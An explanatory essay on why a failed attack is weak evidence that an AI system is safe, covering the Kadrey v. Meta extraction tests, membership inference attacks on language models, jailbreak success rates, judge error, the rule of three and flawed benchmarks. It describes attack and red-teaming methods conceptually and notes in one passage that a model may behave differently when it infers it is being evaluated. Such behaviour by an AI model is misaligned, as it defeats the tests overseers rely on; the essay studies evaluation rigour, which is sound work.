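# When a failed attack is taken as proof that an AI system is safe

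## What a failed attack does and does not show

Attack-based testing measures the safety or privacy of an AI system by having testers act as adversaries. They try to make the system leak its training data, answer a forbidden request or supply a dangerous skill, and record how often they succeed. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for copyright infringement over the training of its Llama language models. Meta's expert witness tried to make the models recite the plaintiffs' books and never got more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Llama is "not capable of generating enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter".

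The court drew a conclusion about what the models can do from testimony about what one expert had managed with one method. It had some support for that step. The plaintiffs' own expert extracted 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the Llama model most prone to recitation, and testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. The court also confined its ruling to the thirteen authors and the record they had built. In its summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office broadened the claim again, based on the same tests, by leaving out the restriction to the plaintiffs' books and writing that Llama "did not regurgitate any works".

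### What testers measure

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness by demonstrating it, but a failed attack produces only a null result, meaning that it did no better than it would have against a system with no weakness. This can happen because the system is sound or because the attack wasn't good enough to expose its flaws.

The standard privacy test is the membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Knowing this can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record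 from that dataset (a member) or a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The attacker can query the model and must guess which kind of record it is. In the simplest version, the attacker looks at the model's loss on the record, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss suggests membership.

The attacker gives every record a score and labels those above a threshold as members. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) defines the true positive rate as the fraction of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate as the fraction of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes the results across all thresholds. It equals the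 probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.0, so a result near chance is one close to 0.5.

Many researchers now prefer to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because accusations are of little use if they fall on non-members as often as on members. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attacker with a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1% correctly names 50 members and wrongly names one non-member, yet the AUC may still be close to 0.5.

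According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), membership inference has become the primary tool for measuring leakage, partly because it bounds the success of other attacks. Anyone who can reconstruct a record from a model can also tell that the model was trained on it, so a model that resisted every possible membership attack would also resist reconstruction. A score of 0.5, or chance level, on one particular membership attack doesn't establish that bound, because a better attack may score higher.

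Tests of refusals and of dangerous skills use a different figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its aim. A common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. A null result in these tests is a success rate near zero. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because these rates reflect the share of goals met. A study may allow hundreds of attempts at one harmful request and record one success if any of them works.

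The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response was harmful. Let α be the true probability that the attack succeeds. A judge that recognises a fraction *t* of harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless ones will on average report a rate of *t*α + *f*(1 − α). With *t* = 0.1 and *f* = 0, an attack that works on 20% of requests would be reported, on average, as working on 2%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends checking the judge against independently assigned labels, and reporting how results vary across complete repeated runs, before generalising from a success rate.

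Differential privacy provides a different kind of evidence. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can change a training procedure's output, no matter who attacks it.

### What a failure does to the odds

How far a null result should lower suspicion depends on two chances. Call *q*₁ the chance that the test finds harm in an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it finds harm in a safe one. An unsafe system then passes with probability 1 − *q*₁ and a safe one with probability 1 − *q*₀. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by the ratio of the two:

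odds after = odds before × (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

Suppose a tester starts at even odds that a system is unsafe and uses a test that never raises a false alarm (*q*₀ = 0). If the attack would expose an unsafe system 20% of the time (*q*₁ = 0.2), a failed attack lowers the odds from 1 to 0.8, and the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. If the attack would expose an unsafe system 95% of the time, the odds fall to 0.05 and the probability to about 5%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the report records only that the attack failed.

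The conclusion also depends on how likely the system seemed to be unsafe before the attack. Someone who put that probability at 90% (odds of 9 to 1) should still put it at about 31% after the strong attack fails.

Repeating a weak attack can make up for its weakness. Fourteen independent failures at *q*₁ = 0.2 multiply the odds by 0.8¹⁴, about 0.044, which is slightly stronger evidence than one failure of the 95% attack. But independence is a strong assumption. If a defence blocks that whole style of attack, the fourteenth run fails for the same reason as the first and adds no evidence.

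Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same formula to show that a high *q*₁ is not enough either. ("Red-teaming" means attacking one's own system.) If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, its failure provides no information, since the ratio is 1. In Kaur's less extreme examples, one failed campaign with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1 lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 50% to 10%, while five failed campaigns with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.85 lower it only to about 12%. Kaur offers these values as illustrations, not as estimates for any real procedure. But *q*₀ can be well above zero when the judge flags harmless answers or when "safe" means less harm than before rather than none.

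### The rule of three

Most tests consist of many small trials. If the trials are independent and harm occurs on a fraction *p* of them, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. This gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If no harm occurs in *n* independent trials, the rate of harm is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were above that limit, a clean run would occur less than one time in twenty.

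The rule comes from medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983 when asking whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the rule of three puts its rate of harmful answers below 3/520, or 0.58%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 0.57%, about one in 174. That result is still compatible with up to about 5,700 harmful answers in every million requests of the same kind. Smaller tests give much higher upper limits. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a check raised no false alarms over 20 components, and the exact calculation gives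 an upper limit of 13.9% on its false-alarm rate.

These limits assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence, but AdvBench prompts are not. Zou, Wang and colleagues built the set for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) by writing 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly showing a language model five of them and asking for ten new ones. According to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), 24 of the 520 prompts are slight variations on how to build a bomb. A model that refuses one of these will very probably refuse the other 23, so all 24 refusals are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

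Survey statisticians correct for such families with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With families of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 and the limit rises to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, the prompts count as about 153, and the limit is near 2%. Kaur, who works through both examples, treats substituting the effective sample size for *n* as a first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly, which also raises the limit.

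The bound may also be impossible to calculate if testers are vague about what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Because the card gives only the number of prompts, readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is relevant to users because they receive individual responses.

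The bound on the rate of harm applies only to prompts selected from the same source by the same method. If a model refuses 520 blunt requests in English, the bound does not cover how it responds to the same requests in another language or deep inside a role-play.

### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur works backwards to find how many prompts a test needs, at a given harm rate, for a clean result to be informative. The first three columns below are Kaur's figures. The last column converts Kaur's likelihood ratios into probabilities, starting from even odds. In that comparison, a "safe" system has half the harm rate of the unsafe one.

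| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Independent prompts needed to keep its chance of a clean pass below 5% | Its chance of passing 520 prompts cleanly | Probability of "unsafe" after a clean run of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% | 49% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | just under 50% |

At a harm rate of 1%, an unsafe system should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a run with no failures should greatly lower the tester's belief that the system is unsafe. At 0.01%, safe and unsafe systems will both almost certainly pass, so the tester learns almost nothing from a pass. Kaur checked whether eight evaluation suites have enough prompts to test for rare harms. Seven contain the 299 needed for a 1% harm rate, but the largest has 2,100, too few for a 0.1% rate. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, which Kaur takes as a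 ceiling on what is feasible, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that if a chemical or biological hazard is that rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, but does not claim that any particular hazard is, since nobody has good base rates for them.

Kaur writes partly to defend benchmarks against critics who think them close to worthless, and calculates that at a 1% harm rate and 520 prompts, a run with no harms carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one. This comparison needs care, because with these numbers the unsafe system should produce about five harms and the safe one two or three, so a single harm is also evidence that the system is safe, though weaker evidence than a clean run. One harm counts against the system only if the rate is below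 about 0.27%, and outweighs a clean run only below about 0.13%. One reproduced failure is enough to settle whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, which no number of clean runs can do.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the central bound dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few estimates for leading models, and Kaur calls the chosen values "defensible rather than authoritative". Other plausible values would change the exact percentages for statistical power, but not the conclusion that current suites are adequate at 1% and inadequate at 0.01%. The eight suites also measure different things (one of them, XSTest, checks for excessive refusal of harmless requests), so the comparison is best used to plan a test, not to rank the suites.

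Kaur points out that the harm rate in the first column of these tables depends on the model, the attack, the scoring rule and how testers sample. A better attack raises it. In Kaur's illustration, one failed campaign with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1 carries as much evidence as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Improving the attack is therefore a far more efficient way to gain evidence than adding prompts to the list. A campaign counts as one trial however many messages it contains, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial.

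### Positive controls

This arithmetic requires a value for *q*₁. To measure it, testers run the same attack on a positive control, a system known to have the weakness or skill. If the attack finds the weakness in 19 of 20 runs on the control, *q*₁ is about 0.95 and a failure on the real target is informative. If the attack finds nothing on the control, its failure on the target is uninformative. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none report the attack's success rate on them. A control can also lead testers to overestimate *q*₁, because the attack will be weaker against the target than against the control if the target behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated.

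The Llama dispute shows how a positive control can make a failed extraction stronger evidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) moved through whole books in small steps. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and they then generated a near-perfect copy of the book from its first few words. That book is in effect a positive control. Such passages covered only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. Because the same method found extensive memorisation of *Harry Potter*, the low figure is good evidence that the model has not memorised Kadrey's novel. So the court's finding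 holds up for at least one of the plaintiffs' books, and the Copyright Office's broader wording is wrong as a statement about Llama in general.

Cooper and colleagues also ran negative controls, which give evidence about *q*₀ as positive controls do about *q*₁. They tested the Llama models on books from 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data, and tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on the in-copyright books. The only passages that crossed their threshold of 0.1% were copyright notices and famous quotations, which appear in many other places.

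### How a null result misleads

The most familiar problem is that the attack was weak. Researchers who propose a defence often test it with existing attacks that were tuned against older defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing models against deliberately altered inputs, gives gradient masking as the typical example. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most affects the output. A defence can obscure the gradient so that the attack fails even though the damaging inputs still exist. The guide therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's work against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, found that many academic evaluations of defences still relied on non-adaptive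 attacks. In privacy research, Carlini and colleagues warned that algorithms that seemed private because they had resisted earlier membership attacks might be vulnerable to a stronger one. Tests of dangerous skills have the same problem when testers use weak elicitation, the prompts, tools, attempts and training meant to bring out what a model can do.

A good attack can still fail if testers run it too few times. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 requests from an earlier study, which had reported that 31% succeeded unaltered with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, 83% succeeded at least once without a jailbreak. The two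 studies used different judges and some of the requests were fairly mild, so the difference between the two figures is only approximate. By the rule of three, 520 requests with one harmless response each are still consistent with a 0.5% chance of harm on every request. At that rate, an attacker who asks 392 times has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Averaging over records can hide a severe failure that the attack did find. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, barely better than chance, yet the first completely exposes one user in a thousand and the second is practically useless. An average can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. On a model that Carlini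 and colleagues trained to classify small photographs, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the easiest to identify as members of the training set. Its average was above chance because it was good at recognising non-members. Averages can hide severe failures in book extraction too. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of sampled passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

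Finally, the test prompts may not represent the cases that matter. Kaur argues that if a model behaves harmfully only on kinds of prompts that the test almost never includes but real users often send, it can pass the test and still have a harm rate close to 100% in use. Adding more prompts from the same source would not fix this. Kaur then compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard set, with 9,089 real queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the log contains mostly ordinary use, and hostile prompts should differ from that. Kaur knows of no large public collection of requests from actual attackers, so the difference between those and the benchmarks has not been measured.

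## Membership inference on language models: near-chance results and flawed test sets

Tests of membership inference on large language models have given contradictory results. In some, the attacks scored close to 0.5, which is chance level and could suggest that the models reveal nothing about their training data. In others, similar attacks scored 0.8 or higher, but in many of those tests the members and non-members differed in date or wording, so a simple program could tell them apart without using the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues reported near-chance results across a wide range of models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (February 2024). Later researchers worked out how much the choice of test texts affects such scores.

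### Four cheap attacks

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The cheap attacks use only these probabilities and require no training. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1, on that text. The loss attack, the simplest of the four, uses only the loss.

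This attack can mislead because some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model trained on them. Almost any model has a lower loss on a standard copyright notice than on an unusual poem. The other three attacks try to correct for this.

One correction divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so its low loss is weaker evidence of membership. If two texts both have a loss of 2.0 but compress to 200 and 400 bytes, their scores are 0.010 and 0.005, and the attacker judges the second more likely to be a member.

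Another attack, Min-K% Prob, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens. Suppose a ten-token sentence has eight ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and two rare ones, such as a surname and a house number, with a probability of 0.01 each. Its average loss is 1.48. If training on the sentence raises the probability of each rare token to 0.05, the average loss over the whole sentence falls by only 0.32, while the average over the least likely 20% of tokens falls from 4.6 to 3.0.

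In the neighbourhood attack, the attacker makes slightly altered copies of the text and subtracts their average loss from the loss of the original. If the model predicts the original much better than the copies, it has probably learned that exact wording. Duan and colleagues made the copies with BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, and replaced 5% of the text in each copy.

Duan and colleagues ran a fifth attack, which takes the target model's loss on a text and subtracts the loss of a second model, the reference model, on the same text. They used a single existing model as the reference rather than training many of their own, which takes far more computation. A suitable reference was hard to find because it should be trained on similar but separate data, and developers who collect text from the whole web end up with overlapping collections. Duan and colleagues tried eight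 candidates, and most performed poorly.

### Why one pass over the data leaves a weak signal

All these attacks work only if training lowers the loss on members more than on similar texts the model never saw. Developers usually train a language model for about one pass over its main corpus, which gives each text very little influence. Duan and colleagues attacked the Pythia models, a family of open models in several sizes. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all, and one pass over the corpus took about 99,000 steps. A 200-word passage, at roughly 270 tokens, made up less than 1/7,000 of the tokens in a single step. Later steps adjusted the same parameters to fit other texts.

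A huge corpus also makes the model better at predicting text it has not seen. The loss on non-members falls almost as far as the loss on members, so the attacker has only a small gap to detect.

Duan and colleagues tested how repeating training data affects the attacks, using models with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Every model trained on 55 billion tokens in total, but some trained on a large dataset once and others on a smaller one up to 14 times. The attacks improved roughly in line with the number of passes. Because the total amount of training was the same, this is good evidence that repetition makes members easier to identify.

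The evidence on corpus size is less direct. Duan and colleagues attacked saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training, each time using members from the latest 100 steps. The scores began near chance, rose sharply over the first few thousand steps, then slowly declined. They speculate that a model overfits when it has seen little data for its size and generalises better as it sees more.

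### The near-chance result of February 2024

The Pythia models were a convenient target because their training corpus, the Pile, is public and has a separate test portion. From each of seven sources within the Pile, Duan and colleagues took 1,000 members from the training portion and 1,000 non-members from the test portion, and cut each text to at most 200 words. They concentrated on models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. The AUCs for the largest model, in a version trained on a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents, were:

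| Source | Loss | Loss divided by compressed size | Least-likely tokens | Neighbouring texts | One reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.497 | 0.559 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.485 | 0.481 | 0.495 | 0.475 | 0.512 |
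| Hacker News | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.533 | 0.515 | 0.565 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.660 | 0.559 |

Outside GitHub, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on a model of any size. If the losses of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss attack's AUC of 0.516 on Wikipedia then corresponds to a gap of about 6% of a standard deviation, so the effect of membership is many times smaller than the ordinary variation in how predictable texts are.

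Duan and colleagues offered two explanations for the near-chance results. One was that data "does not leave much of an imprint" when a model is trained on a huge corpus for about one pass. The other was that members and non-members are hard to separate because they share so much text. They found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared somewhere in the training data, compared with 41.0% for PubMed Central and 76.9% for GitHub. A model may therefore have been trained on much of a "non-member" through other documents.

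To test the second explanation, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less. The loss attack's score on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and the least-likely-tokens attack's score on PubMed Central rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But this filter also selects unusual non-members, which could be easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to membership. They acknowledged this and advised against building benchmarks this way.

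They did not present the null result as proof of privacy. They wrote that the performance of membership inference attacks "could improve via stronger attacks", and described attacks that train many reference models as promising but often too expensive for large language models.

Duan and colleagues also showed that the standard test overlooks some leaks, because it counts only the exact training text as a member. If a company's plans say "Product launch in Q2, 2025", an attacker who can confirm a paraphrase has still learned the secret. The researchers replaced 5% of the tokens in real members with others of similar meaning, then set the loss attack's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of non-members. The attack flagged only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 2.5% of the altered arXiv papers, so it was less likely to flag a lightly reworded member than a text the model had never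 seen.

### When attacks seemed to work

The higher scores came mostly from tests on models whose developers had not set aside a random test set. Researchers had to assemble members and non-members afterwards, and many split them by the model's training cutoff date. WikiMIA, a 2023 test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events after the start of 2023. A model released between those dates cannot have trained on the later pages, so the labels are reliable, but the two groups of pages also differ in the years they mention.

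Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how much an attacker could achieve from such differences alone. Their "blind" attacks never use the model. The simplest finds every date in a text and labels the text as a member if the latest date is before 2023. On WikiMIA, this attack identified 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack that used a model identified 43.2%. A classifier trained on word counts from 80% of the texts reached 94.7% on the rest.

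They did the same with seven other test sets, using dates, word counts or rare phrases. In the table below, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
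| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Word use differs even between papers posted one month apart. Papers posted to arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference with a March deadline.

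Three of the eight margins are less than one percentage point, and most of the blind attacks had an advantage because they learned from labelled members and non-members. The comparison therefore does not prove that the published attacks found no sign of membership. An attack could reach the same score by using dates and vocabulary, so these test sets can't show whether the published attacks detected membership.

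Duan and colleagues had built the two "temporal" sets to demonstrate this problem. When they replaced their Wikipedia non-members with articles created after August 2023, the reference-model attack's score on the largest Pythia model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model and the members' source had not changed. They also showed that someone who relied on such a test to make accusations would make more false ones than expected, because thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the newer articles as members wrongly flagged between 7.5% and 10.3% of the original non-members, depending on the attack.

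Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently reached the same conclusion in the same week as Das and colleagues, and criticized some of their own earlier work. Meeus had helped build the Gutenberg test set, matching members and non-members by original publication date, and had reported an AUC of 0.86 for an attack on it. A word-count classifier now separated the two groups almost perfectly, because the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds to its e-books had changed over time. After the researchers cut the first and last 10% of every book, the classifier still scored 0.889, partly because books Gutenberg released later contained fewer racial slurs and old spellings.

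They counted at least ten new attacks evaluated on such test sets. They also warned that a flawed set can produce a false null result. If a word-count classifier already scores 0.99, no attack can do noticeably better by using the model, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has memorised nothing.

The word-count classifier also helps to explain two of Duan and colleagues' results. They had removed any non-member that shared more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training data, and suspected that this left only unusual files on GitHub, where files repeat a lot of code. Meeus and colleagues' classifier scored 0.679 on the GitHub texts, close to the 0.690 of the best attack on the largest model. On the PubMed Central texts filtered with a stricter 20% limit, it scored 0.783, and the best attack scored 0.792. So the GitHub result is not good evidence that models leak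 code, and the jump in PubMed Central scores after stricter filtering is weak evidence that overlap had been hiding a membership signal.

### Cleaner tests and a positive control

If developers split a corpus at random before training, members and non-members should differ only in whether the model was trained on them. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using 500 members and 500 non-members from each of six Pile sources and leaving out GitHub. All scores were between 0.468 and 0.539. Five recent attacks that had apparently outperformed older ones on flawed test sets did no better than the older ones here.

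This makes the null result more credible, but it doesn't show whether the attacks could have detected a trace if there had been one. Meeus and colleagues also ran a test that can serve as a positive control. They used CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose training data contained canaries, artificial texts planted to measure how far a model exposes them. The loss attack scored 0.509 on canaries that appeared 10 times in the training data, 0.538 on those that appeared 100 times and 0.592 on those that appeared 1,000 times. The best attack, which compared CroissantLLM with Llama 2, scored 0.542, 0.617 and 0.704 on the same groups.

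The loss attack stayed near chance on text that the model had certainly seen ten times. Its failure on text that a model has seen once is therefore very weak evidence that the text left no trace. Ordinary text may be even harder to detect, because the canaries were deliberately unusual, and unusual text tends to be more exposed.

Two benchmarks from 2026 tried to remove the remaining flaws in the test sets. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) separates members from non-members by the order in which a model sees its data. Developers shuffle the corpus before training, so the texts just before and just after any step come from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues took Pythia models saved at step 97,000 and drew 1,000 members from the earlier steps and 1,000 non-members from the next 1,500 steps. Four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505, as they should if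 the two groups are alike.

They then ran six attacks on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The 30 scores ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013, and none was significantly above 0.5. On OLMo 7B, a larger open model, the highest of five scores was 0.521, also within the range of chance.

With a standard error of 0.013, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.025 on either side of each score. The test can rule out an AUC of 0.6 for these attacks, but not one of 0.52. It would also reveal little about rare, severe exposure, because the sample would contain only about one fully exposed text if one in a thousand were fully exposed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks might still work on particular subsets of the data.

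### Why OLMo-Detect found higher scores

Shi, Xiang and colleagues reported better results for the attacks in *OLMO-DETECT* (October 2026). They attacked four OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had published the training data from every stage. The developers pre-trained the models on a huge general corpus, mid-trained them on a smaller collection of higher-quality text, and then post-trained them to follow instructions. The benchmark covers nine kinds of data from these three stages.

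Shi and colleagues first chose non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. They then chose members with similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A blind word-count classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance. The best of the 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.68. It divides the loss by the text's compressed size and is one of the oldest and simplest attacks. The average across all the attacks was 0.58. An attack that learned from labelled members and non-members also reached only 0.68.

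Membership inference attacks worked much better on curated mathematics problems than on other data. Among the attacks that worked reasonably well overall, the average AUC was 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems used in OLMo 2's mid-training. It was 0.90 on a version of the same set used in post-training, 0.74 on a set of harder problems called MATH, and 0.59 on all other data. Mathematical content alone doesn't explain the difference, since the AUC was 0.57 on web pages about mathematics and 0.61 on questions from a mathematics forum. The result also held on OLMo 3, where the five best attacks had AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 on GSM8K.

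Shi and colleagues concluded that repetition wasn't the cause, because web pages appeared nine times on average in the training data and the MATH problems only 1.5 times. Their count may be too low for GSM8K, though. The developers used the GSM8K training problems in mid-training and again in post-training with worked examples added in front, so a count of one version could miss the other.

Much of the difference between 0.68 and CheckMIABench's 0.5 comes from what each benchmark includes. CheckMIABench samples pre-training data in proportion to its quantity. OLMo-Detect weights every training stage equally, and every kind of data equally within a stage, so the curated mathematics sets account for about 28% of the overall average. GSM8K supplied 2.7 million tokens of OLMo 2's training data, compared with 3.9 trillion in the pre-training corpus, so a proportional sample would almost never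 include it. On pre-training data alone, the attack that averaged 0.68 scored 0.59, and the best attack scored 0.61.

Several other differences in design could account for the remaining gap:

- CheckMIABench used Pythia models trained on data without duplicates, while the web pages in OLMo-Detect had appeared about nine times each.
- OLMo-Detect's non-members share few long phrases with the training data, but its members did not have to pass the same filter. A member could be easier to predict because other training documents contain the same phrases, and a classifier that counts single words would not notice.
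- OLMo-Detect includes larger models. The average score across attacks rose from 0.56 on the smallest to 0.61 on the largest.
- Some of OLMo-Detect's sets are small. The web-page set has 134 members and 134 non-members for evaluation, which gives a single AUC a standard error of about 0.035.

Neither team ran its benchmark on the other's models, so nobody knows how much each of these contributes.

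Shi and colleagues also rebuilt seven of the nine sets with randomly chosen members instead of carefully matched ones and ran the attacks again. On web pages about mathematics, the score of the plain loss attack rose by 0.29, while the score of the loss divided by compressed size fell by 0.31. A badly matched test set can therefore make an attack look weaker as well as stronger. A mismatch of the right size could cancel a real signal and bring the score back to 0.5.

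### How researchers used the null result

None of these later papers treats the 2024 result as a guarantee that language models keep their training data private, or names a company or commentator who did. Das and colleagues cite it as evidence that some attacks fail once members and non-members no longer differ in date. Meeus and colleagues recommend the texts that Duan and colleagues released, except those from GitHub, as a benchmark for new attacks. Wang and colleagues cite it on the overlap between members and non-members, and Shi and colleagues compare its results with their own scores for models of different sizes.

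The null result supports the narrower conclusion that someone with only a model's output probabilities and an attack that needs little compute usually cannot tell whether the model saw a particular short passage once during pre-training. This matters in copyright disputes, where an unreliable attack is poor evidence that a developer used a given work. The result gives much less reassurance about texts that a model saw many times, small curated datasets, or attackers with more resources.

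Neither of the 2026 benchmarks includes attacks with many reference models. Wang and colleagues say they left them out because of the computing required. An attacker has to pre-train each reference model, whereas the attacks they ran only had to read the output of existing models. All their experiments took about three days on one A100, a processor common in AI research. Shi and colleagues limit their benchmark to attacks that use a model's output statistics, in some cases with fine-tuning. That limit alone would not exclude reference models, which an attacker trains separately, but training them would take even more computing for their targets, since the smallest OLMo 2 model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues note that attacks with many reference models have since succeeded against pre-trained language models, so their near-chance scores apply only to the less compute-intensive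 attacks they ran.

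## Membership inference repeated with thousands of reference models

The near-chance scores on pre-training data came from attacks that used either no reference model or a single existing one. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) write that such scores suggest large-scale pre-training "may be free from privacy leakage risks". They respond by looking for traces of membership in the models' internal activity. Duan and colleagues had been more cautious, leaving open whether stronger attacks would succeed.

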